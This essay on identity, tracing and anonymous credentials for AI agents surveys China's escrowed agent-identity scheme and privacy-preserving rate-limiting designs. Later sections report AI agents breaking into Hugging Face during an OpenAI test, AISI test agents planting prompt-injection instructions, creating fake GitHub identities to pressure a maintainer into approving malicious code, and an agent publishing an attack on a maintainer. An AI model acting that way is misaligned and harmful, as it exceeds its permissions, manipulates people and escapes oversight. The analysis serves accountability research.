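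New agents wouldn't hide anything from SIC, because her reference is the same for all of them. SIC can group them into one pseudonymous profile, and a single disclosure would link that profile to her name. A different reference for each agent would prevent this, but He and colleagues say it would complicate revocation and the tracing of several agents. The ministry would probably also have to take part whenever she added an agent, so it would learn how many she had.

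The address is of little use to the shop either. The shop can block the agent, but the woman can quickly link another and return. He and colleagues admit that their scheme weakens bans and reputations for this reason. The address still lasts long enough for services to profile an honest customer.

Because all of a person's agents share a reference, SIC can cut them all off without naming her. The cutoff takes effect the next time a service checks a presentation, which is fast enough to stop a busy agent. Only an authorised government agency may request it, so the shop can't. SIC is technically able to act alone, and only procedure prevents it from doing so. The rules don't yet settle which agencies qualify or how a person could appeal.

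### The claim that only attribution has legal force

He and colleagues argue that a cheated shop needs someone to sue. This is part of their broader claim that only attribution carries legal force when an agent's action has legal consequences. In their view, a system in which nobody could ever trace an agent would provide immunity.

The broader claim goes too far, because some remedies have legal force without requiring the woman's name. A law can require platforms to prevent certain harms, and a regulator can fine those that don't. A contract can oblige a customer's agent to leave a deposit, which the shop keeps if the payment fails. He and colleagues accept that attribution may not be enough where prevention or reputation matters more, and that narrower position is easier to defend.

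They also argue that some route to identification is unavoidable because no major jurisdiction allows untraceable digital finance or contracts at scale. That is a good reason for traceability when an agent moves money, but a weak one when an agent asks a builder for a quote. Their examples of lawful access include the legacy of the EU's Data Retention Directive, although the EU's highest court struck down the directive in 2014 as a disproportionate interference with privacy.

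### Which actions leave a record

The "accountability surface" is He and colleagues' name for the set of an agent's actions that leave evidence leading back to a principal. It includes requests with a presentation and messages signed by the agent. If an agent causes harm in some other way, investigators have to rely on ordinary evidence.

The concept helps expose gaps in a scheme that may look complete. A presentation shows that the woman's agent contacted the shop, but not necessarily what it ordered. If the shop kept only the presentation, she could dispute the contents of the order. A signature on the order itself would settle what the agent sent, but He and colleagues treat signing message contents as a deployment detail.

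Requiring presentations in more situations also creates more material for profiling. He and colleagues acknowledge that services will together hold a large body of records that courts can demand. Each service decides whether to require a presentation, so a clinic could insist on one even for a general question that poses no risk to the clinic. A rule limiting presentations to payments, contracts and similar acts would fit the legal argument better than letting services choose.

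### When escrow is proportionate

Identity escrow means that somebody holds a person's identity in reserve and releases it under set conditions. He and colleagues consider it appropriate if three conditions hold:

- The agent's actions have legal consequences.
- Private companies threaten people's privacy more than the state does.
- Courts credibly constrain whoever does the tracing.

If the state is the greater threat, they favour credentials that users control. If nobody can show that courts constrain the tracing authority, they advise "do not deploy escrow here."

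The condition about threats is hard to apply to a national system because people who face different threats would use the same infrastructure. A shopper may have more to fear from data brokers, while a journalist has more to fear from the police. The test provides no way to combine their interests into one judgment.

He and colleagues state that Chinese authorities can compel both agencies. They decline to judge whether China's courts constrain those authorities, because they say they lack the legal expertise. But their test puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the system, so it rules out deployment unless someone has shown that the courts are an effective check.

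Critics of the underlying identity service doubt that such limits exist. When the service was still a draft, the human-rights groups CHRD and ARTICLE 19 warned in *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025) that it would further restrict free expression and hinder human rights defenders. The final rules make enrolment voluntary, although the China Media Project reports that state media are promoting it strongly. Linking an agent is also voluntary, but He and colleagues expect pressure to link to grow as more services demand proof of a verified principal.

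They also predict that agent identities will split between countries with strong legal safeguards and countries without them, because the first group should refuse tracing requests from the second. Such a split would not be strong evidence for their framework. National identity systems rarely work abroad without special agreements, so agent identities would probably fragment even among countries with strong safeguards.

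### Launch and usage

In July 2026, He and colleagues wrote that the system was working in internal tests and would open to the public between July and September. As of early December, SIC and its partners do not appear to have announced a launch or published any figures on usage or tracing. A quiet or limited launch remains possible.

He and his colleagues promised to report the number of agents, principals and traces in later versions of their paper, but set no date. Some of the figures are government data, so they may appear only as ranges or not at all. They also promised not to treat a low number of traces as a success, since it could mean that the system deters misuse, is new or is hardly used. The number of tracing requests each agency refused would be at least as informative, because it would give some idea of whether the legal checks work.

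Other Chinese projects started that autumn, and one of them is easy to mistake for this launch. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) reports that CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud introduced a platform called AI Agent Trust Infrastructure, which gives agents a "digital passport" using the internet's domain name system, digital certificates and a tamper-resistant log. CNNIC takes part in both projects, but the article doesn't mention SIC or the Ministry of Public Security, or describe any way to hide an agent's principal.

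The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, runs another network, which registers agents, checks their identities and helps them find one another. According to Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026), Xiamen became the network's second trial city on 18 September, after Beijing. The network's first commercial use there is an agent that traces the origin of goods traded among the BRICS countries. Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* reports that the institute has since opened the trial to outside applicants.

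### The national standards on agent interconnection

On 26 June, China's market regulator released seven national standards for connecting agents, GB/Z 185-2026, which are separate from the scheme that He and colleagues describe. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) relays a state television report that the standards create a unified identity framework for all AI agents. The standards are guidance and do not make registration compulsory.

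Their main purpose is to help agents from different companies work together. More than 70 companies helped write them, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026). Two of the seven parts cover identity, and the others cover overall architecture, descriptions of what agents can do, discovery, interaction and tool use. A registration provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code and issues its credentials, which the provider can later suspend or revoke. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact.

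The ministry presents the unique code as a way to make agents traceable from the outset. It doesn't mention hiding principals from services, dividing the link between agencies or changing an agent's code from task to task. A provider that followed the standards might still keep principals' names private, but its customers' privacy would depend on the provider's own practices.

Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reports that the first batch of codes had gone to more than 2,000 agents in key industries by late July. This is the only published enrolment figure close to the subject, and it counts codes issued under the standards, not enrolments in the two-agency scheme. It shows that Chinese organisations can issue agent identifiers, but provides no evidence about whether two agencies can keep a principal's name separate from her agents. If services began to ask for a standard code as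 well as a presentation, the woman's agent would carry two unchanging identifiers instead of one.

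## Limiting misuse without naming anyone: anonymous credentials

Under every scheme so far, a shop, an opener, a registry or two state agencies acting together can identify the woman behind the agent. Supporters of anonymous credentials want nobody to have that power. They argue that services can cap or block most misuse without knowing who is responsible, and that many errands, such as asking a builder for a quote, don't require identity.

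Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) applies this argument to agents. Cloudflare accepts Web Bot Auth as a way to identify platforms, but thinks extending it to the platforms' individual customers would create an unacceptable privacy risk. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) explains why sites can limit visitors instead of identifying them. Bots do harm mainly by acting at a scale that people can't match, so a site that knows each visitor is under a limit doesn't need to know who the visitor is or what software they use. Both organisations have something to gain from this approach, since Cloudflare sells protection against bots and Mozilla makes a browser whose privacy features can make its users look like bots.

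*Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, proposes that an issuer, such as a government, give each person one credential, which proves to a service that the holder is a real person without showing which one. The holder has a single pseudonym with each service, different from those used elsewhere, so a service can stop one person from opening a hundred accounts. An agent could also use the credential to show that it acts for a real person. Nothing would stop someone from renting their credential to a spammer, but each rented credential would allow only one account per service.

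### Issuing and showing a credential

Chaum's blind signatures produce credentials that work only once. In 2001, Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published a practical system in which a holder could show one credential any number of times without returning to the issuer or letting anyone link those uses. Many current designs use BBS signatures, which developed from Boneh, Boyen and Shacham's group signature scheme.

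In that scheme, a member's certificate satisfies $A^{\gamma+x}=g_1$, where $\gamma$ is the issuer's secret. A BBS signature adds a factor for each value that the issuer wants to certify:

$$A^{\gamma+x}=g_1\,h_1^{m_1}h_2^{m_2}\cdots h_n^{m_n}.$$

The values $m_1,\dots,m_n$ might include a secret number, a year of birth and a spending limit. The woman in the running example would get and use such a credential as follows.

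1. Her device picks the secret number $m_1$ and sends the issuer a commitment to it.
2. The issuer checks whatever it needs to check about her, adds the other values and computes $A$.
3. When a service asks for proof, her agent raises $A$ to a fresh random power, so every service sees a different number.
4. The agent adds a zero-knowledge proof that this number comes from a genuine signature and that the hidden values meet the service's condition, such as a spending limit of at least £400.

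In the toy arithmetic modulo 23, if $A$ is 9, raising it to the random powers 5 and 2 gives 8 and 12. Someone else's certificate could have produced the same two numbers, so they don't identify her. Even if the issuer and all the services pooled their records, they couldn't tell from the cryptography which customer had shown the credential. A group signature is built in much the same way, but it also includes the signer's identity, encrypted to an opener.

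Proving that a hidden number meets a condition takes little time and data. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, measured a proof that an order was within a client's limit. The proof took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 to check, and was 608 bytes long. Gopalakrishna warns that such a proof covers only the number the agent committed to, which may differ from the one in the real record. If the number comes from a credential, the issuer has signed it, so the service needs to trust only the issuer's records, not the agent.

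### Why European wallets can leave a trail

EU member states are due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. In the two main credential formats, unlike in BBS, the issuer combines each fact about the holder with a random number, computes a fingerprint of the result, and signs the list of fingerprints with an ordinary signature. To prove her age, the woman reveals that fact and its random number. The service recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it is in the signed list.

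This hides her other details, but the clinic and the letting agency could still match her by the issuer's unchanging signature, the fingerprints, or the public key that ties the credential to her phone.

Batches of single-use credentials, each with its own signature and key, stop services from linking their records of the same holder. But the issuer made every signature, so if a service sent it a copy of a credential, the issuer could look up the holder's name. *Towards Accountability for Anonymous Credentials* (Mishra and Burkhart, 2026) classes batches as a weaker form of privacy for this kind of reason. Batches also suit a person who proves her age twice a week much better than an agent with 1,000 tasks a day.

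Alternatively, the wallet can keep the ordinary signature hidden and prove in zero knowledge that it holds a credential with a valid signature. Google's Longfellow system does this, so issuers can keep their existing signing methods. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) notes that such general-purpose proofs require far more computation and bandwidth than purpose-built credentials. It proposes that a bot make one Longfellow proof on its first visit to a site and receive a credential that needs less of both for later visits.

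### Privacy Pass and its three limits

Privacy Pass, the most widely used system for anonymous access, began in 2018 as a way to spare users of the Tor anonymity network repeated CAPTCHAs. According to Mozilla, Apple now uses it for Private Relay, Chrome for hiding users' IP addresses, and the search engine Kagi for private searches.

Its tokens work much like Chaum's banknotes, except that each one allows one request to a website. To limit agents, Cloudflare would have the AI platform log its customers in and allow each a fixed number of tokens, such as 100 an hour. A platform that allowed its customers too many would risk losing the issuer's trust.

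Cloudflare identifies three problems with using these tokens for agents. One is the amount of data. For each token, the device sends 256 bytes and receives 256 back, so getting tokens for 1,000 requests takes about 500 KB before the agent visits any site.

The tokens also don't allow a separate limit for each site. A customer with 100 tokens can make 100 requests in total. If her agent used the same token at the clinic and the letting agency to get more requests, the two sites could tell it was the same token. Cloudflare wants what it calls late origin-binding, in which the agent turns one credential into a different, unlinkable token for each site it visits.

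Finally, nobody can revoke a token once the issuer has signed it. A shop that detects an attack can refuse the current request, but the attacker can still use the other 99 tokens.

### A limit for each site

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) deal with the data and the separate limits. The issuer signs one credential containing a secret $k$ and sets a limit $N$. For each request, the agent computes a tag from the site's name and a counter $n$, which runs from 0 to $N-1$:

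$$t=H(\text{site})^{1/(k+n)}.$$

It then proves in zero knowledge that it used a certified $k$. If the agent uses the same counter value twice at one site, the tag repeats and the site rejects it. The agent can start counting again at the next site, where all its tags will be different. In the toy arithmetic, suppose the clinic's base is 13, the letting agency's is 8 and the woman's secret is 8. With the counter at 1, the clinic sees $13^{1/9}=4$. With the counter at 2, the agency sees $8^{1/10}=3$. (Dividing by 9 in the exponent means multiplying by 5, because $9\times5=45$ leaves 1 modulo 11. Ten is its own inverse.)

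An agent can send many ARC requests at once, but ARC doesn't solve revocation. Cloudflare suggests requiring a single-use token with each request and giving the agent a new one only if the request was acceptable. The agent would then have to wait for one site to answer before it contacted another. A site that withheld the token would also cut the agent off from every other site.

### A balance that the service can refuse to renew

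*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) specifies a credential that works like a prepaid card that the service replaces after every purchase. In the paper's example, a customer buys 1,000 credits and makes a request that costs 50.

1. The customer's device picks a random serial number and commits to it. The service signs a credential for 1,000 credits without seeing the number.
2. To make the request, the agent reveals the serial number and proves in zero knowledge that the credential is genuine and holds at least 50 credits.
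3. The service records the serial number, so nobody can spend that credential again.
4. The agent has already committed to a new serial number and the remaining balance. The service signs a credential for 950 credits without seeing either figure.

The service learns how much credit each request uses but can't connect one request with the next. It can revoke the credential by refusing to sign a replacement. It can also deduct more credit for suspicious requests, so that an attacker runs out sooner.

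Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) also limit the damage from copying. If someone clones an agent and its credential, only the first copy to spend the credential gets a replacement. Schlesinger and Meunier (2026), in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens*, present this as an advantage, because one credential supports only one live session. But if the woman's sub-agents all use the same site, they have to take turns or hold separate credentials.

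A site also has to refuse renewal before it signs the replacement credential. A site under attack can spot a flood of requests in time and stop renewing the credential. The defrauded shop learns of the fraud only when the payment fails days later, and by then it has signed a replacement that it can't recognise. It could hold back the replacement until the payment clears, but honest customers' agents couldn't use their credentials at the shop while they waited.

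Another limitation of ARC and ACT is that a site needs the issuer's private key to check a credential. Cloudflare acknowledges that a credential it issued would work only at sites behind Cloudflare. BBS signatures with pairings would let anyone check a credential using a public key, but would require more computation. Until somebody standardises such a version, these credentials favour companies that already handle traffic for a large share of the web.

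### Quantum computers and the end of ARC

The IETF's Privacy Pass working group adopted *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026) as a draft but stopped work on these credentials (ARC) on 22 July 2026. The group had failed to develop an attractive version whose uses would stay unlinkable even to someone with a quantum computer.

Patton (2026), in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, explains that a quantum computer could recover the exponent behind each tag. In the toy example, it would reveal that the clinic's 4 is 13 raised to the power $1/9$ and that the agency's 3 is 8 raised to the power $1/10$. The denominators, 9 and 10, are each the woman's secret plus a small counter. Real secrets are enormous numbers, so two values that close together almost certainly come from one person. Somebody could store tags today and link them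 when such a machine exists, which Patton thinks could be as early as 2029.

ACT doesn't have this weakness, because its commitments hide the serial numbers as completely as Chaum's envelopes hid the banknotes. A quantum computer could still forge new credentials, but that would affect only future transactions.

Patton also describes a possible replacement for ARC's tags that would compute each tag from a secret polynomial of degree $N$. It would hide the holder perfectly for up to $N$ uses, but that limit would apply to all sites combined, and the work of making each tag would grow with $N$.

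ACT itself is not a standard. The February drafts were individual proposals, due to expire on 17 August. According to Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, Cloudflare and Google were exploring it as a way to limit AI agents. Cloudflare has published a small demonstration in which an agent receives three credits and spends them to fetch a pizzeria's menu.

### What the credentials cost

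Cloudflare measured each scheme with its own code. The table shows Cloudflare's figures multiplied to cover 1,000 requests. VOPRF tokens are a faster type of Privacy Pass token that a site can check only with the issuer's private key.

| Scheme | Server time to issue | Server time to check | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA tokens | 2,690 ms | 37 ms | 812 KB |
| VOPRF tokens | 99 ms | 57 ms | 160 KB |
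| ARC | 1.3 ms | 740 ms | 289 KB |
| ACT | 0.3 ms | 1,785 ms | 2,008 KB |

ARC and ACT use almost no resources to issue credentials but more each time a credential is used. In total, ACT exchanges about two and a half times as much data as blind RSA tokens, which Cloudflare already complains are large. The argument for ACT therefore rests on the control it gives services over each customer, and Cloudflare says much the same.

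Each agent still requires little computation and storage. If a platform's four million customers each had an agent making 1,000 requests a day, checking all the requests would keep about 83 processor cores busy, spread across every service the agents used. The services would also have to store 32 bytes for each used serial number, which adds up to 128 gigabytes a day, though they could delete the entries once the credentials expired.

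### Who vouches for the agent

A limit on each credential does little if an attacker can get as many credentials as they like, so someone has to tie them to something scarce. Apple's version of Privacy Pass ties them to Apple hardware, which Mozilla opposes because access to the web would depend on owning an approved device. Mozilla would accept a phone number, a paid subscription or a well-kept account, since each takes an attacker about as much money or effort as it takes an honest customer.

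Cloudflare, Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify are developing this idea under the name Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). Schlesinger (2026) reports that a May workshop on it decided to treat AI agents in browsers as acting for their users, like any other browser software. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes the resulting design. A party that already knows the customer, called an Anchor, gives her a limited number of endorsements. A site, or a company that handles access for it, acts as the Moderator and exchanges an endorsement for a credential with a balance. The Moderator can raise or lower the balance as the agent behaves well or badly.

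For example, the woman's VPN provider could endorse her, and her agent could use the endorsement at the letting agency's site. The agency would learn that one of the Anchors it trusts had vouched for her, but not which one. If the agent then bombarded the site with requests, she would lose the balance on her own credential. Schlesinger and colleagues write that the user bears the consequences of the agent's actions without the site learning her identity.

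Hiding the Anchor means the Moderator can't give someone with a strong endorsement a larger starting balance than someone with a weak one. Mozilla acknowledges that the starting balance has to suit the weakest Anchor on the list. An attacker can also collect several endorsements and get a credential from each. If each credential allows 100 requests before the Moderator cuts it off, someone with three endorsements gets 300.

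rud.is' *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) objects that people will farm tokens on a large scale, and that the likely remedy is to require approved hardware after all. This is a serious worry, since 10,000 farmed endorsements at 100 requests each would allow a million requests. Mozilla's answer is to have browsers report, in encrypted form, which Anchor stood behind each visitor, so that a site can learn each Anchor's rate of abuse without learning anything about individuals. The MoLE draft has a heading for this mechanism but only a note to write the section. A personhood credential would make farming harder because each person could get only one from an issuer, but somebody would then have to check that every applicant was a distinct person.

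MoLE is at an early stage. *MoLE Protocols* (2026) describes two ways to make endorsements and three ways to make credentials. The IETF has opened a mailing list to discuss the design but has not assigned it to a working group.

### Blocking someone without knowing who they are

Running out of credit is the mildest sanction, and a customer with a new endorsement can start again. Anonymous blocklisting is stronger because it excludes the person behind a bad act, even if the service discovers the act much later.

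In 2007, Patrick Tsang, Man Ho Au, Apu Kapadia and Sean Smith published Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials (BLAC), a scheme that works on the same principle as signature revocation in Intel's EPID. When the payment fails, the shop can add a ticket from the fraudulent order to its own blocklist. The woman's agent then can't prove that it didn't produce that ticket, so the shop turns it away.

The blog Cryptography Engineering points out that this is practical only while the list stays short. With 400 customers banned and one proof required for each on every visit, an honest agent that made 1,000 visits a day would have to make 400,000 proofs daily.

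In *zk-promises* (2024), by Maurice Shih, Michael Rosenberg, Hari Kailad and Ian Miers, the agent keeps a private record of its own standing, and zero-knowledge proofs ensure that it changes the record only as the rules allow. At each visit, the agent gives the service a one-time "callback". If the service later finds a problem, it publishes the callback with an instruction, such as deducting ten points or banning the holder for a month. The agent regularly checks the published callbacks for its own, applies any instructions, and proves to the next service that it has done so recently.

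This allows penalties that fit the offence, and a customer doesn't need a proof for every stranger on a list. However, a banned agent can keep working until its next check. If services accept a check from the last 24 hours, a busy agent could complete up to 1,000 more tasks after the shop published the ban. Services could demand more frequent checks, but that would mean more work for everyone.

An anonymous ban is also hard to contest. If the payment failed because of a bank's mistake, the woman would have to show that the order was hers in order to appeal, which gives up the anonymity the scheme was protecting. A blocklist shared by several services would need something like the delay in Chaum's design, which allows time to contest complaints.

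### A secret that overuse reveals

A harsher sanction is to make cheating reveal the cheater's identity. David Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor used this idea for digital cash in 1988. Customers stayed anonymous unless they spent the same coin twice, which gave the bank enough information to identify them.

The method depends on the fact that one point doesn't determine a straight line but two points do. Suppose the woman's credential contains the secret 7, and arithmetic is modulo 11. For one permitted use, her agent has the line

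$$y=7+3x.$$

Each request determines a value of $x$, usually by hashing the request, and the agent must reveal the matching $y$ with a zero-knowledge proof that $y$ is correct. If $x=2$, then $y=13$, which leaves 2 when divided by 11, so the service sees the point $(2,2)$. This doesn't reveal the secret, because a line through $(2,2)$ exists for every possible secret. For example, $y=5+4x$ also passes through it, and would mean that the secret was 5.

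Now suppose the agent uses the same permission for another request, with $x=5$. Then $y=22$, which leaves 0, and the service has a second point, $(5,0)$. It can work out the slope:

$$\frac{0-2}{5-2}=\frac{-2}{3}=3 \pmod{11}.$$

The slope is 3 because $3\times3=9$, and 9 is the same as $-2$ modulo 11. The secret is then $2-3\times2=-4$, which is the same as 7 modulo 11. For the next permitted use, the agent gets a new line with a different slope that still starts at 7. Points on different lines don't reveal the secret, so an honest agent stays anonymous however many permissions it uses. The polynomials that Patton describes rely on the same fact, but they have enough unknowns to stay hidden for $N$ points instead of one.

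The consequences depend on what the secret can be used for. If the issuer recorded the tag $4^7=8$ when she enrolled, it can look up her name. Unlike a scheme with an opener, this one gives nobody the power to identify her before she breaks the limit.

The secret could instead control a deposit. In *ZK API Usage Credits* (2026), Davide Crapis and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin propose a way to pay anonymously for calls to AI models. A customer deposits money once in a program on a blockchain, then makes many calls, each with a proof that the deposit still covers the cost. If she uses one permission for two different calls, anyone who sees both can recover her secret and claim the deposit. She also puts up a second sum, which the provider can destroy if a request breaks its rules. The provider can't keep this money, so it has no direct financial reason to accuse honest customers.

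Exposure by overuse poses a danger for agents that it doesn't pose for people with banknotes, because an agent can overuse a permission by accident. An operator may restore an agent from a backup, or run two copies that both use permission number 12. If each copy sends a different request, the two requests together reveal the secret of a customer who never meant to cheat. In designs that compute every line from that secret, anyone who learns it can also recognise all her earlier requests, so a software fault at the shop could make the clinic's records linkable. A platform would need a reliable shared counter before giving its agents these credentials.

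### An opener only where a service asks for one

Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's 2001 design already included an optional way to identify a holder. If a service requires it, the holder encrypts her identity for an agreed authority and proves that she has done so correctly. Otherwise, she shows only the credential, and no authority can identify her.

This would let the woman's agent use one credential differently for each errand. The clinic would learn only that she was over 18, while a shop that ships before payment could require an opener, a party able to reveal her identity. But services might require an opener out of habit, and an agent trying to complete the errand would probably agree.

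Mishra and Burkhart would attach an encrypted trail to every showing instead. They are concerned about people who sell credential checks online, for example by proving to a website that a stranger is over 18, and they fear that governments will reject anonymous credentials altogether if nobody can investigate such sales. To open a trail, the police would need probable cause and a judge's warrant, and would then have to decrypt it jointly with the judge and one or more privacy organisations. If the police and the judge colluded, the privacy organisations could detect the misuse and block further openings. Mishra and Burkhart argue that phones are nearly fast enough to produce the trails. Their design gives investigators much more than an optional opener would, but nobody could show a credential without leaving a trail.

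### One serious act within the limit

The main objection to doing without an opener is that a limit caps the number of requests regardless of how much harm each one can do. A limit of 100 requests a day makes it impractical for one person to flood a site, but it doesn't stop someone who needs only one request. If 400 cheats on a platform each place a single £400 order and never pay, the shops lose £160,000 without anyone exceeding a limit.

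Rescorla and Barnes largely concede the point. Their system can limit how much a bot does, but it doesn't support audits of a bot's behaviour or, in general, lists of individual bots to allow or refuse. They write that controls which depend on knowing the abuser's identity "are incompatible with anonymous authentication." They add that patterns such as attempts to log in with stolen passwords are harder to detect when a site can't link the attempts.

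Supporters have a good reply for many ordinary transactions, which is that businesses can remove the opportunity for misuse. If the shop required payment before shipping, or a deposit it could keep, it wouldn't need the woman's name. The builders could charge a few credits for each quote to stop anyone wasting their time with hundreds of fake enquiries. The clinic and the letting agency's search page need only a limit on use.

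However, a deposit protects the shop only up to the amount deposited. A customer might put up £400 to buy £400 of goods, but few people would or could put up enough to cover a break-in at a hospital or the leak of a company's customer records. If the scheme has no opener, victims of harms that large must try to trace the culprit through payment records, IP addresses and the platform's logs, which may not identify anyone.

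## Whether tracing reaches the party responsible

An agent's identity may lead to the wrong person. People who want every agent to carry a name and people who want an authority to hold the name in reserve both assume that it leads to someone answerable. In the running example, a trace of the fraudulent orders could end at the woman when somebody else controlled her agent, or at a stranger she had paid to enrol in her place. He et al. acknowledge that the "definite" legal person their system finds may not be the responsible one.

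### From the action to an agent

Identity schemes record what an agent signs or presents, but an agent can do harm without signing or presenting anything. Suppose the woman's agent, while collecting quotes, copies one builder's confidential prices into a public forum. The builder has a signed request for a quote, but no signature connects the agent to the forum post. To trace the post to the agent, investigators would have to compare times, wording and server logs.

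Evidence of this ordinary kind solved the Hugging Face case. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face didn't know who was behind it. OpenAI says its staff contacted Hugging Face the next day only as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

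OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly named itself on 21 July, five days after the disclosure.

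The match depended on both companies keeping logs and on OpenAI's willingness to come forward. The server name might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, but a criminal group would have tried not to leave such a clue and would not have helped. Some details took longer to settle. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face corrected its account of outside parties' roles on 30 July. An unknown party had set up one of the systems involved and labelled it with the name of a known testing project.

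*Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) summarises a workshop held by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Participants warned of a "traceability crisis", because today's logs are designed on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind each action. They thought investigators might come to rely on probabilistic attribution, which estimates how likely it is that a given party was responsible. A match that is 90% likely to be right could satisfy a civil court that requires only that a claim be more probable than not. But if victims brought 1,000 such claims, about 100 would be against the wrong party.

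### Stolen keys, lent keys and hijacked agents

A signature shows which key signed but not who used it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face partly used credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online, and the storage account belonged to an ordinary customer of the other company. If those credentials had been tied to verified names, a trace would first have led to the people who had lost control of them. Non-frameability doesn't prevent this, since it protects a member only while nobody else has her key.

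He and colleagues exclude stolen keys and compromised devices from their analysis. Research on traceable anonymity commonly does the same, but the omission matters more for agents, which often keep their keys on servers and use them without human supervision. Keys that expire after ten minutes limit what a thief can do with a copy, but they help much less if the thief controls the machine and so receives each new key.

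Someone who lends a key can later claim that it was stolen, and the trace looks the same whether the key was lent or stolen. If courts readily accept this claim, lenders will escape responsibility, but if courts reject it, people whose keys really were stolen will be held liable for other people's frauds.

An attacker can also take over an agent without access to its key. Agents read web pages and messages as they work, and they may treat a stranger's text as an instruction. In July 2026, agents being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tried to exploit this weakness in other people's AI tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agents planted instructions where they expected other automated systems to read them.

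Suppose hidden text in a flat listing makes the woman's agent order goods from the shop for delivery to someone else. Nobody steals her key, and every signature is valid. The trace leads to her without any technical error, but the person responsible wrote the listing and never dealt with the shop. If any record identifies that person, the property website probably has it.

If the agent that searches for flats had permission only to read listings and send enquiries, the shop would reject its order. The audit system that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose could show that the order followed a visit to the listing, though someone would need to have kept a copy of the page, and such detailed records are a privacy risk.

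The law could also make the culprit's identity less important. Participants in the IST workshop favoured deciding in advance who is responsible for each part of an agent's operation, for example through strict liability, which applies even without fault. If the platform were strictly liable for hijacked agents, the shop could recover its money without finding whoever wrote the listing. The platform can also do more than the woman to make hijacking harder. But the shop would then need to know only which platform ran the agent, so the argument for recording the woman's name would be weaker.

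### Copies and sub-agents

If the woman's main agent and its sub-agents share one key, as they can in China's national scheme, a trace can show only that one of them acted, not which one. This makes little difference if she is liable for all of them, but it matters if another company supplied the sub-agent at fault.

The AISI test showed a similar problem with accounts instead of keys. Staff ran a security exercise 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. In the most serious case, an agent created several fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used them to press a project's maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. The agent also left behind accounts with instructions for reusing them, and later agents reused them.

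One agent therefore had several accounts, and several agents could use the same account. AISI could tell which agent did what because it had a transcript of each run. Its security monitoring had detected unusual data leaving its systems, and staff stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. Someone who saw only the GitHub accounts would have had much more trouble telling how many agents were involved, or that one organisation was running them all.

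Delegatable anonymous credentials are one remedy for shared keys. They let each agent have its own key without showing services whose agent it is. The issuer signs the woman's public key, she signs her main agent's key, and the main agent signs the sub-agent's key. An ordinary chain of signatures would show all three keys to the letting agency, including the woman's, which would be the same everywhere. With a delegatable credential, the sub-agent instead proves in zero knowledge that it knows keys and signatures satisfying

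$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk_{i-1},\,pk_i,\,\sigma_i)=1 \quad\text{for } i=1,2,3.$$

Here $pk_0$ is the issuer's public key, $pk_1$ to $pk_3$ are the keys of the woman, the main agent and the sub-agent, and $\sigma_i$ is the signature on $pk_i$ by the holder of $pk_{i-1}$. The sub-agent also proves that it knows the secret key matching $pk_3$. The letting agency learns only that a chain of three signatures leads back to an issuer it trusts. In a design that Mira Belenkiy and colleagues published in 2009, the proof grows in proportion to the number of links.

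The basic version hides everyone in the chain, so nobody can trace a fraud unless the sub-agent also encrypts a tag for each link in the chain, which a designated "opener" can decrypt, as in a group signature. Even then, a main agent that creates its sub-agents' keys could keep copies and sign as any of them, and a clone of a sub-agent would have the same chain as the original. The chain also shows only who authorised whom, and the harmful instruction may have come from someone else.

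Keeping the key in a security chip, as direct anonymous attestation does, prevents copying, so a thief who copies an agent's files does not get the key. But the chip will usually sign whatever the software on its machine sends it, including requests from a hijacked agent. Several copies of an agent on one machine can share the chip, and an owner who wants to rent out an identity can forward a customer's requests to it over the internet. If the agent runs in a data centre, the chip belongs to the platform or its cloud provider, so the woman still depends on them.

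### From the agent to a principal

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts. He had rejected code that the agent submitted. The agent posted the article on its own website and linked to it from its GitHub account, so there was little doubt about which agent had published it. But nobody knew who ran the agent, and Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that there was "zero traceability" to whoever was behind it.

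He found from GitHub's activity data that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours into that stretch. A follow-up post on his blog, The Shamblog, treats this pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but the pattern revealed nothing about the owner.

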